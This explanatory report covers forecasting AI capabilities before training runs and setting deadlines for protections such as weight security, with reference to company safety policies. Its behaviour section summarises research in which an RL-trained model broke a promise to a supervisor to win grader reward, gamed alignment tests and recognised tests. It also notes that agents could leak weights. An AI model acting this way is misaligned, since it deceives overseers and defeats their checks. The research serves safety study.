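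Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% for ordinary agents and 87% for the best, a gap of about 1.7 logits. At the example run's slope, a gain that large would take more than 50 times as much effective compute. Prompting and tools probably don't explain the whole gap, since the best agents may also have better underlying models. The gap is still a good reason to test the predecessor with the strongest tools the team can build, and then to add an allowance for tools nobody has built yet. An allowance of 0.5 logits would raise the example run's forecast from 70% to 79%.

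The size of the allowance should depend on who might hold the weights and for how long. A thief can keep improving the tools around stolen weights for years, so a forecast for judging weight security should include a larger allowance than one for judging the first months of a public release.

### Forecasting behaviour

The forecasts so far cover what a model can do if it tries. Reviewers also want to know what it will tend to do, but they have much less evidence about that. The best-studied tendency is reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes will earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its attempts in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that simply does what the developer wants, so reviewers can't distinguish the two with ordinary tests.

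*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed. The researchers wrote false documents, such as news articles and academic papers, describing what the grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leadership wanted. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents with those roles reversed. They counted a difference in the copies' behavior as reward-seeking if it matched what each copy had been told the grader rewarded.

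They applied this to checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during the run.

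The result also appeared, more weakly, in harmless choices, such as which of two equivalent ways a program should build a list. Across 14 programming evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during RL, while their preferences among other authorities changed relatively little. To check the method, the researchers measured a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

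This is good evidence that RL increased reward-seeking in one line of models, but weaker evidence about the next one. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published checkpoints from before and after RL. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 probably had much less RL than o3, which might explain the difference, but a forecaster would need to know how much RL produces the effect, and on what kinds of task.

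*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) is an attempt to predict how training will change a model's traits, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation relates the change in a trait to the trait's association with reproductive success, which is replaced by reward in RL. A trait that tends to occur in highly rewarded attempts becomes more common, even if it didn't contribute to the reward. In a small simulated model, the equation closely tracked the rise and fall of such traits, but a trait that never occurred could not spread.

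Reinforcement learning (RL) can quickly make a rewarded habit more common. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model makes excuses to its grader in 20% of its attempts, and that those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.5. If each round of training favours attempts in proportion to their reward, the odds of an excuse rise by a fifth each round. The share of attempts with excuses reaches 23% after one round and more than half after eight. A developer could make a rough version of this calculation before an RL run by sampling the starting model on the planned tasks and checking which habits correlate with high reward.

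*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, generalises this approach into a framework that breaks the change in a trait into separate, measurable training pressures. The framework predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model in which enough variety in the training tasks makes reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

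If the prediction holds, reviewers should look closely at a plan to add many new kinds of RL task, even if the total compute stays the same. Developers add variety because it makes models more generally useful, so the same change could improve a model's abilities and worsen its motives. These frameworks can suggest which traits to watch and in which direction they are likely to change, but they can't yet give a figure for behaviour like the example run's 70%.

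The team then has to measure those traits during the run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 experiments by the same researchers, recommends testing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training, not only after deployment. It also gives a reason to distrust good results on ordinary alignment tests, since a reward-seeking model may pass them by working out what the tester wants. In the full paper, models sometimes recognised even the reward-seeking tests as tests.

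### How good the forecasts have been

Most of the recent forecasts of AI ability have been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on political and economic questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

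| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

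Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were more optimistic than most. The FrontierMath error is about 3.5 logits. At the example run's slope, closing a gap that size would take more than 3,000 times as much effective compute. The slope for mathematics was surely steeper, but the error is still far larger than anyone would have expected from the example run's standard deviation of 0.4.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also took percentages too literally. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial beside a rise from 10% to 20%, but both represent about the same amount of progress (0.7 and 0.8 in logits). Reviewers should be especially careful when the predecessor's score on a dangerous-capability test has just doubled to 4%, because a steep rise may follow.

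These were mostly forecasts of when AI would reach a given score, so they also had to guess how much compute companies would buy and how quickly methods would improve. A developer planning a run knows the first and can measure the second, so it should do better than Todd's forecasters. Todd was also assessing their own work, though the assessment was unfavorable. Even so, almost all the errors were underestimates, which matter most for safety, and reviewers would be unwise to treat overestimates and underestimates as equally likely.

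The pace of improvement may also change from one model to the next. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

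*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

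If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup in overall progress has to come from methods improving faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would require methods to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

In the example run, the developer expected its methods to become three times as efficient between the predecessor and the new run. If they improve 2.5 times as fast over the same period, the gain is 3^2.5, or about 16-fold. The run then has about 94 times its predecessor's effective compute, and the forecast rises from 70% to 83%. That is outside the original range, even though the planned training compute is still 3×10^26 FLOP.

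The developer would probably notice the change if it measured its methods again after the small-scale tests. At budget approval a year earlier, it could only have assumed a rate of improvement, and the old rate would have been the natural choice. The trend is hard to determine even with plenty of data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several curves to past progress, including a straight line, a line with a sudden bend and an exponential. These curves can match past progress similarly well but give quite different forecasts, so the early forecast should include at least one case in which progress keeps speeding up.

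Better forecasting won't remove every dispute, because people also disagree about models that already exist. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If two teams with access to internal data can disagree about a finished model, a forecast for one that doesn't exist yet needs a wide margin.

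## From the forecast to the protections required

The forecast for the example run is a score of about 70% on a dangerous-capability test, with a wide range on either side. A security team can't prepare from that figure alone, because it needs to know which protections the model will require, how well they must work and when they must be ready.

### Tolerances and indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the organisation SaferAI, adapts a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It starts with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Ideally this combines a probability and a severity, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer can instead set a probability for a described event. The paper gives the illustrative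 example of a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. That limit is lenient compared with American aviation rules, which allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane.

The developer then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a sign of how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a hacking test. A key control indicator is a sign of how well a protection works, such as how often attempts to get past a filter succeed. The developer sets their thresholds in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own.

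Suppose the company tolerates a 0.1% chance a year that somebody steals its model and uses it in a mass-casualty attack. Its experts think a thief with a model at the threshold would have a 5% chance of succeeding. The company must then keep the chance of theft to 2% a year, since 2% × 5% = 0.1%. If its best security still leaves a 4% chance of theft, it must accept twice the risk or build a weaker model that gives the thief only a 2.5% chance. Campos and colleagues think developers will often face this choice, because few protections exist against the most serious risks and capability is the main thing a developer can adjust. If the company can't meet the control threshold, they want it to halt development until it can.

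The hard part of this calculation is estimating the 5%. The framework suggests getting such figures from structured surveys of experts. A survey might ask which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. A test built from the answers would give some evidence about harm outside the laboratory.

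According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from the University of Oxford, most developers skip this step and use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. These thresholds leave out factors such as who the likely attackers are. They also make the required protections hard to justify, since a score of 75% on virology questions doesn't imply any particular standard of network security.

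Campos and colleagues place most of this work before the final training run. By then the developer should have:

- worked out step by step how the model could cause harm
- set its risk tolerance
- chosen the indicators and their thresholds
- used scaling laws to predict which protections it will need

The risk indicators still have to be measured during training and before release, and testers need a chance to look for dangers that nobody expected. Their findings may require a change to the list of protections. For instance, a model that can read very long documents may use papers a user supplies to help them build a weapon, even if it learned nothing about the subject in training.

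### The chance of crossing

Suppose the company's policy puts the capability threshold at 75% on the test. The central forecast of 70% is below that, but the forecast is uncertain, so the reviewers need the chance that the finished model will cross the threshold:

1. The threshold in logits is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10.
2. The central forecast is 0.85 logits, which is 0.25 short.
3. The slope has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the run covers 1.26 tenfold increases in effective compute, so the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.4 × 1.26 = 0.50.
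4. The threshold is therefore 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 standard deviations above the forecast. A normally distributed quantity lands at least that far above its mean about 31% of the time.

If better prompting and tools that nobody has built yet add 0.5 logits, the central forecast rises to 1.35, which is 0.25 above the threshold, and the chance of crossing it more than doubles to about 69%. The reviewers should use the 69% figure when deciding on weight security, because someone who stole the weights would have years to improve the tools.

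Adding 0.5 logits to the forecast has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 75% to about 65%. Such a gap is called a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues report that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should include a margin to cover later gains in capability, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and protections that attackers get around. They find that developers often leave the margin out. A company should not raise the forecast and lower the threshold for the same reason, because that counts the same margin twice.

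Most policies have several thresholds, and strong weight security may be necessary if the model crosses any of them. If the chances of crossing are 31% for biology, 20% for hacking and 15% for automated research, and the three are independent, the chance that the model crosses at least one is 1 − 0.69 × 0.80 × 0.85, or 53%. Abilities tend to rise together, so the true figure is probably between 31% and 53%. Ziosi and colleagues found that company policies usually treat each risk separately, with no method for combining them.

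### Three decision rules

A company could act on the central forecast alone. For the example run, that forecast is 70%, which is below the threshold, so the company builds no extra protections and accepts a 31% chance that the run crosses it. With the allowance for tools, the forecast rises to 79%, which is above the threshold, so the company builds all the protections. This rule takes little effort to apply and is easy to explain, but it treats a 49% chance of danger the same as no chance. It would make sense only if preparing needlessly were as bad as being unprepared.

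Skipping the nine-month security project is usually more expensive than doing it. Suppose the project costs $50 million. If the company skips it and a checkpoint then crosses the threshold, the company must stop the run and do the project anyway. Nine months of idle chips would cost about $657 million, bringing the total to $707 million. At a 31% chance of crossing, skipping the project costs $218 million on average, over four times the project's price.

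That suggests a second rule, which is to act whenever the chance of crossing exceeds a stated figure. On these numbers, the break-even point is 50/707, or about 7%. If half the chips could be used for other work, it would be about 13%. Both figures leave out harm to the public, and including it would lower them. They also assume that a company without the protection does stop. If it carries on instead, it saves the $657 million and leaves other people with the risk.

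Under this rule, a company that acts at 10% would still start, without protections, a run with a 9% chance of crossing. If its estimates are too low, it will start such runs unprotected more often than it realises. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost–benefit analysis a poor fit for safety decisions under great uncertainty, partly because some harms have no sensible price. They mention robust decision making, an alternative from climate planning that tests each option against many possible futures instead of one set of probabilities. They add that nobody has really established how well any of these methods suits frontier AI.

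The most cautious rule is to prepare unless the company can rule out a crossing. Since no forecast can honestly put the chance at zero, the rule needs a numerical cutoff. If the cutoff is 5%, the example run is well above it. The company could get below 5% by cutting the run to about 1.3×10^26 FLOP, or to 6.7×10^25 with the allowance for tools, which is barely more than the predecessor used. In practice, the company would prepare for almost every large run under this rule.

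Errors under this rule usually mean that the company builds a protection it doesn't need, or doesn't need yet. The money is seldom wasted for long. If the run after the example run increases effective compute another 18-fold, its chance of crossing is about 84% even without better tools, so the company will very probably need the protection one model later. But strict security slows researchers down every day, and filters block some innocent questions. If a company keeps preparing for dangers that don't appear, its staff may also take the next warning less seriously.

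The cautious rule seems best for slow and reusable protections such as weight security. A stated probability is more sensible for measures that the company can add in a few weeks. Refusing the run altogether should require stronger evidence than either, because a false alarm would leave the company without the model.

### Setting the dates

The chance of crossing grows as training proceeds, so the same calculation can supply deadlines.

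| Compute used | Day of the run | Chance the checkpoint is over the threshold | With 0.5 logits for better tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7×10^25 FLOP | 39 | Below 0.1% | 5% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 58 | 1% | 23% |
| 1.5×10^26 FLOP | 87 | 7% | 45% |
| 2×10^26 FLOP | 116 | 16% | 57% |
| 3×10^26 FLOP | 174 | 31% | 69% |

If the company will accept a 5% chance of holding a dangerous checkpoint under weak security, the new security must work by day 39. The nine-month project then has to start nearly eight months before launch, so the company must order it at budget approval rather than wait for the small-scale tests. Filters and rules for users aren't due until staff start using the finished model.

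Protections can also be late. If the security project has a 40% chance of missing its date, and the finished model has a 69% chance of crossing the threshold, the company has about a 28% chance of both. So the list should state how confident the team is in each date. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method by 1 January 2027 that would find ways past its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It stated "moderate confidence" in the date because this was a research problem, and finished on 6 October 2026. The goal is a control indicator with a deadline, though Anthropic didn't tie it to a particular training run.

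### Acting without proof

Anthropic has also used something close to the cautious rule. Its policy in 2025 required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of security and deployment measures against sophisticated non-state attackers, although the company had not determined that the model needed these measures.

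Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing ASL-3 protections for future models when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require them. Starting early gave Anthropic time to test and refine the measures before they became essential. The company kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold, and acknowledged that they might sometimes affect legitimate requests.

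The decision was about releasing a finished model, so it is only indirect evidence of how a company would treat a planned run. Caution was also easier because the protections were already built. In a discussion of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one commenter asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The protections may be identical, but the difference matters if other promises take effect only when a model officially reaches ASL-3.

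In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic went further and declared that it had met a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the gain. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

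A central estimate can be awkward to act on, as the months before the declaration show. In August Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of its report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. At 1.97, a company that acts on its central estimate does nothing, while one that must first rule out a doubling would already have acted. On 6 November Cotra judged from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against a crossing by mid-July.

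It was reasonable for Anthropic to base the decision on an expectation, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. In a filing on 2 November, it had admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic expects a doubling, but they can't check the forecast or identify a protection that the declaration required by a particular date.

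### Whether a probability can bind anyone

Figures like 31% may be unable to delay a valuable training run, because someone who wants approval can change the assumptions behind them. Dropping the allowance for tools lowers the estimate from 69% to 31%, and then reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers it to 20%. Neither change would look outrageous in a meeting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and a percentage calculated from an estimated slope could easily do both.

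The doubt is justified if the reviewers argue about the probability while the chips sit idle. They can avoid this by using the probability before the run starts to write conditions that don't mention it. For the example run, the approval could require the team to stop at 6.7×10^25 FLOP unless the new security has passed its test. If the team has to stop, it tests the checkpoint, which has a forecast score of 55%. If the checkpoint scores 55% or less, training may continue to 10^26 FLOP, where the team tests again. If it scores 65% or more, which is the threshold minus the safety margin, training stays stopped until the security passes. The team refers any score in between to the reviewers.

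The test needs enough questions to tell 55% from 65% reliably, and somebody must have the authority to stop the run. But an auditor can check what the checkpoint scored, whether the team stopped and whether the security passed, so nobody has to agree on a probability during training.

At budget approval there is no checkpoint to test, so the decision rests on an uncertain forecast. That forecast has to justify a $50 million project that the company will probably need soon anyway, and companies buy insurance on worse estimates. A developer can also record its forecasts and check whether about three in ten of its 30% warnings come true. That would take a long time with only a few large runs a year, so the developer should practise forecasting on small ones.

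## Checking that weight security will be ready

Weight security must be ready before any other protection on the reviewers' list, because a thief could copy the first checkpoint and no later fix could recover the copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, counts one clear case and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's design and enough chips to run it, and might be able to work out the design from the weights. In 2024, running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

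### RAND's five security levels

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from attacks on outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers each level is likely to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures it adds |
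|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, basic access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, elite outside testers, two independent layers of defence |
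| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly standard products and good habits. SL3 is designed for an attacker who already has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. At SL4 the company builds its most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software, which may change how it sets up a data centre.

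Hardware can help by limiting how fast data can leave the building. If the example run produces 10^12 weights at two bytes each, the file is 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it out in 27 minutes. A device that physically can't send more than one megabyte a second would need 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. One megabyte a second is still enough for about 250,000 tokens a second of ordinary model output. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

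In 2024 RAND judged that companies could complete most of its urgent measures within about a year, but that the leading companies had not yet fully done so. It thought the defences needed against the strongest attackers might take about five years. SL5 was not possible at the time, and RAND expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

### Where the companies are now

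That assessment of the companies is out of date. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) rates leading developers' security as broadly equivalent to SL3, with some SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, lets only approved programs run and restricts how much data can leave its network, although at SL4 hardware would enforce that restriction. The rating is one writer's judgement, and companies keep many of the relevant details secret.

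The same article describes three lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026. Unauthorised people used access given to a contractor to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had restricted because of its hacking ability. A badly configured website system revealed information about that model early, and Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Nobody is reported to have taken weights in these incidents. But RAND lists supplier security reviews and training to prevent configuration errors under SL2, so a company can have some SL4 measures and still make mistakes that SL2 is meant to prevent.

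Attackers are also improving. According to the article, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Because the levels depend on which attackers a system can stop, a company that changes nothing may drop a level. Reviewers should rate its defences against the attackers expected during training and afterwards.

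OpenAI strengthened its defences in August 2026, after tests of a model called Astra. The company reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, the higher of its two thresholds. It added encryption and other protections for the weights, restricted access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules. These steps were sensible, but the weights already existed by then.

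No company is close to having SL5 available on demand. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard developed with security staff from leading AI companies. Its goal is for developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. This requires years of work on buildings, hardware and staff vetting. Developers also have to approach chip makers while new chips are still being designed, because security features can't be added to finished ones.

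### What the companies' own rules require

A reviewer needs to know which security level the planned model requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 company policies. Eleven include measures to secure weights, but only eight include conditions for halting development. The policies of Cohere, Amazon and xAI include the security measures but not the halting conditions.

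Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, recommends roughly SL2 for models that give significant help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that can fully automate it.

OpenAI applies its own security standards, set out in its April 2025 framework, which it was still applying to Astra in August 2026. The framework requires "High" security controls for a High model during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which controls would be sufficient. Another clause, quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, extends the need for extra protection during development to models "forecasted to reach" Critical. This clause comes closest to a requirement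 before training, but it doesn't set a date or describe the controls.

For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to maintain the ASL-3 protections it introduced in 2025. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind, or that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, but doesn't commit to reaching that level alone.

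| Company | Capability | Security | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Continuously, with no deadline tied to a training run |
| Anthropic | Novel weapons or automated research | At least ASL-3 for weapons; monitoring and security research for automated research. About SL4 is an industry-wide recommendation | No date for SL4 |
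| Google DeepMind | Weapons or hacking | About SL2 | When a model reaches the capability level |
| Google DeepMind | Accelerated or fully automated AI research | About SL3 or SL4 | When a model reaches the capability level |
| OpenAI | High | OpenAI's High standard | During development |
| OpenAI | Critical | Not specified in the framework | During development, including when forecast |

ASL-3 and SL3 sound alike but cover different attackers. Anthropic (2026) records that in May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security standard had to stop. Reducing the risk from insiders is a main goal of SL3.

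The gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendation now matters because Anthropic says it has met the threshold where the recommendation applies. Its securities filing of 10 November 2026 said it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. At that threshold, its policy recommends roughly SL4 for the industry. For Anthropic itself, the July policy instead promises closer monitoring and ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that two of these projects had begun by April.

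None of these rules clearly requires a company to finish its security before an ordinary training run starts. The reviewers therefore have to take the security level from the company's policy and use the forecast to set an earlier deadline themselves.

### What a reviewer should ask for

The reviewer first needs a list of every place the weights will be, including backups and copies sent to testers. If the team keeps one checkpoint a day during a four-month run, it will have about 120 sets of weights by the end. Staff will then make altered versions, such as models with refusals removed for safety tests. Some of these may be more dangerous than the public model, yet never go through a full evaluation. RAND distinguishes five environments that need protection: training, research, internal use, public access and copies run by other organisations, so a list that covers only the training cluster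 would miss most of them.

For each place on the map, the team should list the people and systems that can copy the weights, separately from those that can only use the model. Most research doesn't require a copy. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people authorised to access weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. A company with 400 authorised people should at least be able to explain why each of them needs access. Anthropic's ASL-3 plans included temporary access, approval by more than one person and a stated reason for each request. The list should also cover AI agents, since an agent with an engineer's permissions could leak weights if it misbehaved or if an outsider took control of it.

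The reviewer should then ask for the results of tests in which skilled outsiders attacked the actual training environment. RAND recommends giving these testers substantial funding, access to the system's design and a chance to act as insiders. They can try to get a harmless file the size of the weights out of the environment. The reviewer needs to know whether they succeeded, how far they got and whether the security team noticed.

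Such tests are better at finding weaknesses than at proving safety. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that this chance is below 2% would take about 149 attempts with no successes, and the result would apply only to attackers like the testers. A company that needs to keep the yearly chance of theft below 2%, as in the earlier example, can't show by testing alone that it has met that limit.

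Strong results in one area don't make up for a gap in another. Excellent network security won't stop someone from bribing an administrator, so averaging the scores would hide the weakness that an attacker is most likely to use.

For each missing control, the reviewer needs a completion date, the name of the person responsible and the test the control must pass. The plan should also state what happens to the run if the work is late. Controls that depend on new buildings or chips should come first, because hiring more engineers in the final month won't produce them.

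### A timetable for the example run

Suppose the developer now has 72,000 chips instead of 50,000, which shortens the example run from 174 days to 121, or about four months. The nine-month security project began two months before the planned launch, so it will have seven months left at launch. If training starts on time, it will finish about three months before the missing control is ready.

The company also has a smaller cluster of 12,000 chips that already meets the required standard. At $2 per chip-hour, its choices are:

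| Choice | Model ready after planned launch | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait seven months | 334 days | Up to $736 million in idle chips |
| Train a smaller model on the secured cluster | 121 days | Forecast score falls from 70% to 52%, and up to $347 million in idle chips |
| Start on the secured cluster and move to the full one when the control is ready | 298 days | Up to $613 million in idle chips, plus the work of moving |
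| Start now and accept the gap in writing | 121 days | No idle chips, but up to 133 days with dangerous weights and a missing control |

The idle-chip costs are upper limits, since the company would use many of the chips for other work. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, they will be about 2.8 times as efficient after a seven-month delay. The company could then train an equally capable model with about a third of the compute, saving roughly $270 million. If it instead uses the new methods at full scale, the forecast score rises to 79%, above the 75% threshold, and the reviewers have to consider a different run.

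The smaller model uses 5×10^25 FLOP, the same as the predecessor, so all its improvement comes from better methods. That may be enough for a company that mainly wants a new product, but not for one trying to match a competitor's best model. Starting on the secured cluster and moving later brings the full model forward by only five weeks compared with waiting. It might still be worthwhile if the engineers can use the months before the move to find faults in the training setup.

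Accepting the gap requires nothing of the company, so it needs the closest scrutiny. Suppose the run crosses the threshold at 2×10^26 FLOP, on day 80, and the chance of theft without the missing control is 8% a year. Over the remaining 133 days, the chance of theft is about 2.9%. If a thief has a 5% chance of using the weights successfully in a mass-casualty attack, the risk of such an attack is 0.15%. The model has a 69% chance of crossing the threshold at all, which lowers the risk to 0.10%. The company would use up its whole yearly tolerance in a little over four months, before counting any other risk.

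A written risk acceptance should name the missing control, the attackers it was meant to stop and the person who accepted the risk. It should also list temporary measures, such as cutting the number of people with access, and set a compute limit at which training stops if the control still isn't ready. Without that limit, a control due in seven months can easily take ten while the run continues.

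Another option is to start 27 days before the project is due to finish. The run would reach 6.7×10^25 FLOP, the stopping point set earlier, just as the control is due to be ready. If the project is late, the run stops there. This option saves up to $93 million compared with waiting the full seven months, and keeps the chance of holding dangerous weights without the control at about 5%. It is probably the best choice for a company that insists on the full-sized model.

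### Does strong security slow research too much?

Strict security can slow research. Engineers need approval for tasks they used to do right away, new software takes longer to install, and some work has to move to particular buildings. RAND acknowledges that SL4 sacrifices significantly more productivity and convenience than SL3, and its experts disagreed about whether the benefits justify this. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, in which case much of the spending on SL5 would be wasted.

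The size of the slowdown depends on how the restrictions are designed. If researchers can run experiments through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, the company can restrict copying without stopping much research. It can also apply the strictest rules only to its most dangerous models, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes, and ask staff which restrictions get in their way. A permanent 10% slowdown would set research back about five weeks a year. That is a serious loss, but much less than the seven-month wait in the example, which happened because the company started the security work too late.

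Protecting research ideas as strictly as weights would be much more disruptive than protecting the weights alone. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on a valuable method in a short conversation. Containing it may therefore mean limiting what colleagues tell each other. Reviewers can require tight control of the weights without applying the same rules to every research discussion.

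Competition makes the objection stronger. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause to add protections while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Thieves can also choose the easiest target, so one company's move to SL4 protects the public less if a competitor has an equally capable model behind weaker defences. But a company whose model is ahead of the rest can't make that argument, because its weights are the ones most worth stealing. Weak security could also give a competitor a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

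The objection is weakest against SL3, which leading companies already roughly meet, and strongest against measures that rule out whole ways of training. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires each protected area for weights to be in a single facility, and large transfers between facilities to travel on encrypted physical media. Developers that spread a training run across distant data centres might have to exchange updates once a day by courier, or give up the approach. The draft leaves open whether encrypted long-distance connections could ever be secure enough against the most capable states. A developer planning a run across several sites needs to know this before choosing the sites.

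## Checking that deployment safeguards will be ready

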